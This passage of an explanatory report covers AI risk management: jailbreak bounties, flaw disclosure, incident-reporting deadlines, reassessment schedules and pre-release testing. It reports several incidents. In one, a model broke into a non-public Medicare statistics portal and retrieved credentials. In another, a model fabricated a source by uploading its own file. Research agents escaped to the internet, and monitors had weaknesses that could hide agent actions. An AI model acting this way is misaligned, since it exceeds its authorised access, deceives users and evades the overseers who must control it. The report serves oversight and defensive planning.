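Finally, one flaw may affect many models. A flaw in a provider's model can reach every deployer that built on it. An attack that works on one company's model may also work on a competitor's, because developers train their models in similar ways. With ordinary software, a company can look up a vulnerability by its number in a public catalogue and check whether its product contains the faulty component. Jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) are hard to number this way, because two with different wording may exploit the same flaw or different ones. The supplier can't test every product that might be affected, but it can tell its provider, which can warn other customers and developers.

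### Bug bounties and legal protection

A *bug bounty* is a standing offer to pay outsiders for reports of flaws. The one OpenAI opened in 2023 covered security holes but not harmful answers from its models. Developers have since added separate rewards for *universal jailbreaks*, single methods that get a model to answer a whole set of forbidden questions.

Anthropic has published results from two such contests. In the first, in 2024, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype safeguard for a reward of up to $15,000. Nobody got answers to all ten forbidden questions, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a more usable version. Four of the 339 participants got through all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid them $55,000 in total. The results suggest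 how much protection a developer may give up to make a safeguard usable, though the second contest also had more participants.

In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got its model to answer ten biology questions. It chose the participants and made them sign confidentiality agreements. A prize for the first complete success gives people little reason to report a narrower flaw, which may be all an attacker needs. The supplier would do better to pay for each new flaw according to its severity, and to publish roughly how many hours people spent looking for flaws.

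Researchers also need legal protection. Someone who tests a safeguard may be breaking the terms of service, and the company could close their account or sue. A *safe harbour* is a company's promise not to do either if the researcher follows stated rules, such as using only their own account and stopping if they see other people's data. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research, but this doesn't stop a company from suing, and it may not cover someone who tests whether a chatbot gives biased or dangerous advice.

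A deployer's safe harbour doesn't bind its provider, so even if the supplier promises not to pursue the chemist, the provider might still suspend the supplier's account because of what she typed. The provider's written permission for red-teaming should therefore cover outside researchers too. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, protects certain employees who report serious dangers, but not outside researchers like her.

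### How much to publish

People disagree most about publishing flaws that could help someone make a weapon or break into computers. Supporters of full publication argue that other developers can't check for a flaw they haven't seen, and that companies may leave secret flaws unrepaired. Opponents reply that attackers will also read the published details. Software researchers commonly give a company 90 days to release a patch before they publish a flaw, so that publication mainly endangers people who haven't updated. This compromise works less well when close variants of the attack still succeed after the repair. It fails for open-weight models, because the developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded.

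Secrecy also has drawbacks, as Anthropic's request for more detail about GAO's chatbot test shows. A sensible compromise is to publish the kind of flaw, the versions affected, the success rate, the effort required and the dates of the report and repair. The researcher can then share the exact prompts only with the affected providers and vetted testers. If the flaw only makes an agent quote the wrong price, the supplier can publish everything after repairing it.

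Companies also have to decide whether to publish incidents they discover themselves. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* reports that OpenAI knew its agents had hijacked a dormant German wiki but didn't disclose it, and later said the episode wasn't a security incident. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published six reports and *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which covers unexpected or concerning model behaviour more broadly. In the earliest case, from October 2025, a model that couldn't find a source uploaded its own file to the internet and cited it, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

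Any OpenAI employee can now flag an incident for review. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports that the company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. It has no fixed limit for complex cases, which may involve notifying outsiders. The framework is better than having no stated deadlines, but OpenAI still decides what to publish, and the most serious incidents could take the longest.

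### Legal deadlines

| Rule | Who reports | What | To whom | How fast | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law | The market surveillance authority where the incident happened | At most 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Formally 2 August 2026, but the high-risk rules start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
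| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Signatories whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk | Serious incidents involving the model, including serious cybersecurity breaches | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | The underlying duty in Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
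| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, meaning those trained with more than 10^26 operations | "Critical safety incidents", mainly death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises such a risk | The state's Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority, such as the police, if danger is imminent | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 1 January 2026 |
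| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Serious safety incidents, broadly as in California | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

Under Article 73, a provider can send an incomplete first report before it finishes investigating and add the rest later. A deployer that discovers a serious incident must inform the provider immediately, then the authorities. The operator should add these authorities to its incident contacts.

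The reports in the table go to public authorities. An operator could meet every deadline without informing the organisation harmed by its system, so the operator's own procedure needs a separate rule for notifying victims.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI asked an unreleased model to find out how much the government spent per person on skin medicines in communities in Victoria, Australia. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that when the model had trouble finding the figures, it got into non-public parts of a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. The model ran commands there, wrote files and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed anyone's medical records.

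Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the response from documents released to parliament in November. The dates below are in Australian time, so they differ from reports that date the breach to 18 June.

| Period in 2026 | Delay | Where it arose |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 days | OpenAI hadn't noticed the breach. It had recorded it internally by 12 August. |
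| 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI was checking the facts. |
| 10 to 11 September | Almost 36 hours | OpenAI's email sat unread in an inbox for tip-offs from the public. |
| 11 to 15 September | 4 days | Services Australia validated the report, with a weekend in between, then took the portal offline. |
| 15 to 19 September | 4 days | The news moved up through government to the prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute. |

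The longest delay was in detection. OpenAI found the breach only because the Hugging Face incident in July led it to review old runs. It says its current monitoring would have caught the activity and alerted staff. Services Australia hadn't noticed the breach either. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

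OpenAI chose to wait the next 29 days. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* quotes Kwon's admission that "our response here was not good enough." He said the company had wanted to understand more before contacting anyone, and had learned that it was better to give notice with partial information.

The extra time didn't settle all the facts. In its email, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, and a government briefing on 18 September repeated this. Ten days later, OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) gave a fuller account, which according to IT-Online included the retrieval of credentials. By then, the government had rated the incident "low" impact. An early notice should therefore list which points are unconfirmed and when the next update will come, and the recipient should review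 its severity rating after each update.

OpenAI also chose a poor way to report the breach. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports Kwon's explanation that staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. An inbox that someone checks once a day is adequate for reporting a possible weakness, but not an actual break-in. After a break-in, the sender should also telephone the organisation and the national cybersecurity authority, and keep trying until a person confirms receipt. KBC reports that OpenAI notified the New South Wales government of a later incident within 48 hours.

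### Which duty would have applied

Probably none of the four rules in the table required OpenAI to report the breach. Article 73 covers high-risk systems on the EU market, and this was an internal research model acting on an Australian website. Article 55 and the Code probably didn't apply for the same reasons. SB 53 was in force, but nobody was hurt and OpenAI found no harm close to the law's threshold for a catastrophic risk, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The RAISE Act hadn't taken effect.

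If the rules had applied and the reporting periods had started on 12 August, the deadlines would have been 15 August in New York, 17 August under the Code's limit for cybersecurity breaches, and 27 August in California. All three dates are before 10 September. But the reports would have gone to officials in New York, Brussels and California, who would have had to decide whether to tell Australia.

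Australian law seems to have let OpenAI decide whether to report the break-in. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged that notification was at their discretion and said they would welcome a legal duty to notify. The deputy prime minister said in September that the break-in raised questions about whether OpenAI had broken the law, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

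On 10 November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that Australia would make AI companies report such incidents, under legislation planned for 2027. The recommendation behind this, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), was only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) adds that a new regulator would be able to penalise companies that don't notify the government "rapidly". The government hasn't said how many days that means. HeadTopics expects companies that report in time to get some protection from penalties, which could encourage them to report before they know how bad an incident is.

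The portal went offline 88 days after the breach. If OpenAI had notified Services Australia within 48 hours of 12 August, the agency could have acted about 27 days sooner. A reporting deadline wouldn't have shortened the first 54 days, because the reporting period starts only when the company learns of the incident.

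## When to reassess and what to decide

OpenAI found the Medicare breach largely by luck. An operator can rely less on luck by deciding in advance what will trigger a reassessment and what it will do if the new results are bad.

### Calendar, event and measured change

| Timing | Example for the laboratory supplier | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | A full assessment every September | Nobody has to notice anything first | A problem that starts in October can last 11 months |
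| Event | A new model version, tool or group of customers; an accident; a newly published attack | The supplier tests when the risk is most likely to have changed | Someone has to hear about the event and realise that it counts |
| Measured change | The share of orders that customers correct doubles | It can reveal changes that nobody announced | It covers only what the supplier measures, and evidence takes time to build up |

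If problems begin at random times and are found only at scheduled reviews, the average delay is half the interval between reviews: six months for yearly reviews and about six weeks for quarterly ones, which cost four times as much. Measurement can be faster. The betting monitor described earlier needs about 75 checked answers to detect a rise in the error rate from 10 to 20 per cent, so a chemist who checks 20 conversations a week would find it in about four weeks. But 20 random conversations will almost never include an attempt to obtain a restricted chemical. For rare misuse, the supplier has to reassess the system whenever a new attack is published, and make someone responsible for watching for new attacks.

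Event triggers for reassessment work best when nobody can dispute whether the event has happened. If the trigger is "any significant change", an engineer with a deadline can decide that a change isn't significant. "Any change to the model version, instructions, tools, permissions, data sources, languages or customer groups" is much harder to avoid, and the supplier can still give small changes a small test.

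Small changes can also add up, as with marginal risk. If a team investigates only updates that lower accuracy by more than two points, monthly losses of half a point will never trigger an investigation, even though accuracy will fall six points in a year. The team should therefore compare each version with both the previous version and the last one it fully assessed.

### The EU Code of Practice

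The EU's voluntary code for the most advanced general-purpose models uses all three kinds of timing. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* describes lighter evaluations, full assessments and a regular review of the company's own rules. Either the supplier or the hospital could copy this structure, although the code doesn't apply to them.

Companies run the lighter evaluations at trigger points they choose, such as a certain amount of training, wider user access or a new tool. Automated tests are enough for these evaluations. Each company has to justify its trigger points in its *framework*, the document that explains how it manages severe risks. If a result is worrying, the company tests more broadly or moves to a full assessment.

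A full assessment has four steps. The company identifies the risks, analyses each one, decides whether they are acceptable and, if they aren't, adds protections and starts again. It can reuse earlier work that still holds. It must do all this before releasing a model, and again when it has reasonable grounds to think that its argument for the model's safety no longer holds. The Code gives five examples of such grounds:

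- a condition that the company itself named in advance has come true;
- the model's capabilities, behaviour or access to tools have changed materially;
- people are using the model, or building it into systems, in materially different ways;
- a serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one;
- new evidence or better test methods suggest that the old results were wrong.

The first of these is the most useful idea in the Code, because it requires the company to write down, before release, the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate its argument. The supplier could do the same with its red-team results. It tolerated the finding that a chemist could get poor advice on a forbidden subject after 29 hours, partly because better advice was available elsewhere. It should record that this reasoning fails if the agent's advice becomes better than a public chatbot's, or if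 someone publishes a way to get that advice in ten minutes.

If the company deliberately changes a model, it must finish the full assessment before the changed version goes on the market. If an update is needed for another reason, the Code requires it only "within a reasonable amount of time". The company must also update its reports on its most capable models at least every six months, unless, for example, the model has not changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month.

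The company also has to review the framework at least every 12 months, or sooner after an incident that casts doubt on it. The review covers whether the rules are still good enough and whether the company followed them. If the company changes the framework, it must add a dated entry explaining what changed and why.

If the risk is unacceptable, the company must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add protections and assess it again. The main weakness is that companies choose their own trigger points and decide what risk is acceptable, although the EU's AI Office sees the unredacted documents. The experts who led the drafting also warned that nobody at the AI Office was responsible for following developments in frontier AI.

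### Regression suites

Full assessments are too expensive to repeat after every small update. Software teams therefore keep a *regression suite*, a set of tests that they rerun after each change to see whether anything has broken. The supplier could build one from its 151 combinations, the failures it has already fixed and some ordinary conversations.

The team should compare versions test by test. Suppose the old version of the agent passes 570 of 600 tests and the new one passes 572, because 14 tests that used to fail now pass and 12 that used to pass now fail. If all 12 new failures involve hazard warnings in German, the supplier should reject the update, even though its total is slightly higher.

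Some of the new failures may be due to chance. An agent that passes each of 600 tests 98 per cent of the time will fail about 12 tests per run, mostly different ones each time, even if nothing has changed. The supplier should rerun each newly failed test about 20 times on both versions, which is possible only if the provider still offers the old one.

Regression suites become less reliable over time for several reasons. A manufacturer revises a safety data sheet, and the suite now marks the correct storage advice as wrong. The supplier starts serving Polish customers, but the tests are all in English and German. Engineers also adjust the agent until it passes, which may fix its answers only for the exact wordings in the suite, as happened with the supplier's repair after the chemist's report.

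A test suite that has passed every time for a year may provide little information about the agent. The supplier can test the suite by breaking the agent on purpose, for instance by deleting its instructions on hazard warnings, and checking that the suite fails. The supplier can also hide a fifth of the tests from the engineers and replace some of the ordinary conversations with recent ones every quarter. It should keep the tests that came from real accidents, with their expected answers up to date, because those failures have already happened.

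### Change plans agreed in advance

A maker of medical AI in the United States has an additional problem, because a significant change to a device may need a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). That can discourage manufacturers from fixing a model that has become less accurate. Since December 2022, the law has let the FDA authorise a *predetermined change control plan* together with the device. The agency's guidance for AI software, which it finalised in December 2024, describes three parts:

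1. A list of the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make.
2. A protocol for each one, covering the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and how users will learn of the update.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

If a later change fits the plan and passes its tests, the manufacturer can release it without another submission. For the X-ray model, the plan might cover one new type of scanner. The manufacturer would collect 1,000 images from three hospitals that use the scanner, and release the update only if accuracy stayed within two points of the authorised version's, both overall and for each age group. Extending the model to children would probably need a new submission, because changes made under the plan must stay within the device's intended use.

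The main advantage of such a plan is that the manufacturer and regulator agree on the pass mark before either has seen a result. But the plan covers only changes that the manufacturer foresees and chooses to make. If a hospital's patients change and the model doesn't, the plan requires a new test only if the manufacturer included one. Such plans also suit narrow models better than language models, because one update to a language model can alter thousands of behaviours that nobody could list in a protocol.

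The supplier can still get part of the benefit by contract. It could ask its provider for 30 days' notice of a new model and access to both the old and new versions during that time. It could also set its own pass marks before the notice arrives.

### Thresholds tied to actions

Developers of frontier models use a similar idea for dangerous capabilities. Their frameworks name a capability and the protections that must be in place once a model has it. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. This means that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

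OpenAI had acted before it was certain that Astra was at this level. On 7 August it determined that Astra might be, according to its paper *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It already monitored Astra's training runs and tests, and it began to require monitoring whenever Astra used tools. Work with Astra also had to meet the company's strictest security rules, and many projects stopped until they did. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

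Any threshold needs a rule for uncertain results. Suppose the supplier has decided to withdraw the agent's hazard advice if more than 10 per cent of it is wrong, and the chemist finds 12 mistakes in 100 answers. The true rate could be from about 6 to 20 per cent. If the supplier waits until it is sure that the rate is above 10 per cent, customers may get bad advice for weeks. If it acts whenever it can't rule out a rate above 10 per cent, it will sometimes withdraw advice that was good enough. Waiting too long is the worse mistake for hazard warnings, while withdrawing too readily is worse for questions about prices, so the supplier should set a different rule for each.

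A model can also reach the highest level in a framework, which leaves no further threshold for deciding when more protection is necessary. Most of OpenAI's framework dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and the company is rewriting it now that models are reaching the highest levels it describes. To avoid running out of thresholds, the EU Code calls for at least one level that the model hasn't reached.

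Anthropic changed what it would do in response to a measurement, rather than the measurement itself. In its earlier policy, it pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate for a model's capabilities. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the version in force since 24 February drops that pledge, and that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

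The argument for the change is that a pause by one careful developer may achieve little if less careful ones continue and take the lead. The argument against it is that the decision to pause now depends on what competitors are doing, even though having a close rival doesn't make a model safer. If several closely matched companies adopt the same rule, none of them has to pause.

The new policy relies more on public goals with dates. In February, Anthropic set a goal of developing, by 1 January 2027, an internal method that could find jailbreaks of its chemical and biological weapons safeguards as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met the goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it ran on its biological-weapons filters between April and September. A dated goal lets outsiders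 see whether the company was late. But Anthropic judged its own success, and a target for better testing doesn't commit the company to any action if the tests go badly.

### What companies did in 2026

In the spring, Anthropic held back Claude Mythos because it was so good at finding software vulnerabilities. TechTarget's *News brief* reports that this led the Trump administration to reconsider its decision to drop security reviews of AI models. OpenAI restricted the release of Astra, and Axios reported on 1 September that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber capabilities.

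Pausing training is a more drastic step. Right after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped its frontier models in research from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then examined each project before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it tried smaller ones, then restarted it on 28 August.

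This didn't prevent another escape. In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again. According to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company then set teams of agents to attack its own research environment. They found unknown software flaws and badly configured services that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these and resumed training on 1 October. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors, which leaves open the possibility of a difficult one.

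The attacks on OpenAI's own systems also benefited others, because one of the flaws was in Brotli, a data-compression tool that much web software relies on. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), Brotli's developers had corrected the code in February without realising that the flaw was a security problem, and hadn't released a new version. They have now released one. The same article reports that METR and Redwood Research, another outside evaluator, had found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations hadn't verified the repairs.

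OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters, the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, cites it as a model held back for safety reasons. Models now need a safety review before they move from research to use by staff, and another before they go to customers. OpenAI has also introduced *safety cases*, structured arguments, with evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable.

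At the end of November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the start of training for its next one from November to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company is using the six weeks to move technical staff to safety work and build better protections against model theft. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA* adds that the delay isn't a response to any incident, and that Anthropic will extend it in January if its progress is unsatisfactory.

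The delay shows that a company can still pause after dropping its promise to do so, and how much depends on the company's judgement. Anthropic will resume when it is satisfied, and OpenAI said in September that it would resume when it was confident in its new safeguards. Outsiders can't check either condition. A better condition would be a test set in advance, such as "no agent reaches the internet in 2,000 hours of attempts, with an outside evaluator watching".

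Both companies say that slowing down was costly, but investors don't seem to have punished Anthropic for it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news, though one day's trading is weak evidence about the long-term cost. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate and objects that its race to build more powerful AI encourages others to race too.

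### Pre-release testing in the United States

In all of these cases, the company that would profit from a release also decided whether the model was safe enough. Government testing could provide a second opinion. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to set up a voluntary framework that lets developers give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that the order expressly rules out compulsory licences or approval.

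The White House said on 3 August that its voluntary AI testing framework was final, but Wang (2026) reports in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House did not disclose the document, the test metrics or a starting date. The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Separately, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed in May to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, adding to its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. TechTarget says these agreements allow testing in classified environments.

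Supporters of voluntary testing can point out that it started without waiting for Congress, and that testers can change their methods as fast as the models change. Companies may also be more open with a partner than with a regulator who can block a product. Customers could provide some of the pressure that the law doesn't. An executive quoted in PYMNTS's *White House Tests AI Hackers, Skips Open Models* expects that once one bank asks whether a model went through federal testing, every bank will add the question to its questionnaire.

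The first argument for mandatory testing is that a voluntary scheme can't reach companies that would rather not take part. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, also argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. His American AI Security Act, which he introduced with the Republican Mike Lawler on 10 November, would require developers to give the National Security Agency access before a first release and again after "substantial modifications". The agency would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension. Developers would generally have to act on its recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

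Some developers also want binding rules. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the danger depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold back a model when something looks wrong. He has called for mandatory testing by the government or third parties, and for risk assessments that also cover models used only inside the companies.

That last point matters because the summer's attacks came from models during training and testing. A review that begins shortly before release would have come too late for most of them. A provider that releases monthly updates also could not realistically wait 30 to 60 days for each one, so much would depend on what counts as a substantial modification.

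A legal duty also achieves little without capable testers. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that the center, now renamed, has no permanent leader, has stopped publishing its research and gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. If a law lets a company proceed when the government's review is late, an understaffed reviewer would approve models by default.

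The case for making assessment mandatory is strongest for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them once they are released. Two people who described a meeting with officials told Reuters that the voluntary scheme excludes these models, PYMNTS reports.

### Risks that appear after release

A threshold works only for a danger that someone has thought to define. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent.

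Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. Their frameworks concentrate on categories chosen in advance, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and don't describe how the company would detect a new kind of threat. A model could therefore pass every promised test after release while people used it to cause a harm that isn't on the list. Every company also scored below 25 per cent on saying how much risk it would accept, often because its framework used words like "severe" without a way to measure them.

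The scores measure what companies promise in writing. A company may look for new risks without having promised to, or make a promise and break it. Scoring also involved judgement, and the criteria came from earlier work by some of the same researchers. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy and OpenAI is rewriting its own, so individual scores may be out of date. Companies could have scored higher, though, as one that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

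Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear explanation. A public record of changes, like the one the EU Code requires for the AI Office, would make weakened commitments easier to spot.

### A year's schedule for the laboratory supplier

The supplier can put all this into two tables, one for the work and one for the decisions. All figures are invented, and the hours spent on events depend on how many occur.

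| When | Test | Owner | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every night | Software runs fixed questions through the live agent; someone reads the summary each week | Engineer | 26 |
| Every week | Check 20 random conversations, at ten minutes each | Chemist | 173 |
| Every month | Review refusals, corrected orders and planted misuse attempts | Sales manager | 36 |
| Every quarter | Attack the agent with new wordings; spend half the time exploring without a script | Outside tester | 80 |
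| Each new model version or change to instructions or tools (about six) | Run the regression suite and the 151 combinations | Engineer | 72 |
| Each new permission, language or customer group (about one) | Redo the threat profiles and the red-team goals they affect, then open access in stages | Security lead | 60 |
| Each incident or relevant published attack (about four) | Reproduce it, then search old conversations for earlier cases | Engineer | 40 |
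| Every September | Redo the list of deviations, the spill conversations and the full red-team test | Security lead | 250 |

The total is 737 hours, a little under half of one full-time job. The supplier chooses September because orders peak in December and it wants time to fix any problems the assessment finds. It includes unscripted exploration to address the gap in the companies' frameworks. This exploration is also the easiest item to cut in a busy quarter, so the security lead reports any missed hours to the head of operations.

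The security lead doesn't work for the sales manager. The EU Code similarly expects the executive who monitors risk not to run the part of the business that creates that risk.

| Trigger | Immediate action | Who may order it |
|---|---|---|
| A restricted item ships without approval, or an order looks dangerous | Stop all orders through the agent | Anyone in the warehouse or on the sales desk |
| A published attack works even once in 60 tries | Send every question about restricted chemicals to staff | Engineer on call |
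| The chemist's checks can't rule out an error rate above 10 per cent for hazard advice | Replace the advice with a link to the data sheet | Chemist |
| The nightly score falls five points below the last fully assessed version | Return to that version, or limit the agent to prices and stock | Engineer on call |
| The monitoring or the logs fail | Stop all orders through the agent | The order system does this automatically |

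Any one of these people can stop the agent without asking a manager, but the head of operations and the security lead must both agree before it restarts. This makes the agent easy to stop, even if the stop proves mistaken, and reduces the chance of restarting it by mistake. The American guidance of October 2026 on incidents in training and testing takes a similar approach, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. It advises operators to confirm that monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown controls work before they restart an agent, and to resume only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk.

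People will hesitate to switch the agent off if they expect chaos. The agent takes 50,000 orders a year, or about 200 each working day. At six minutes an order, stopping it completely would add 20 hours of work a day for the sales desk, enough for two or three people. The supplier therefore trains three employees from other departments to take orders, and switches the agent off for an hour every quarter to check that they can cope. Most of the actions in the table stop only part of the agent's work, so the chemist can withdraw hazard advice while customers continue to order flasks.
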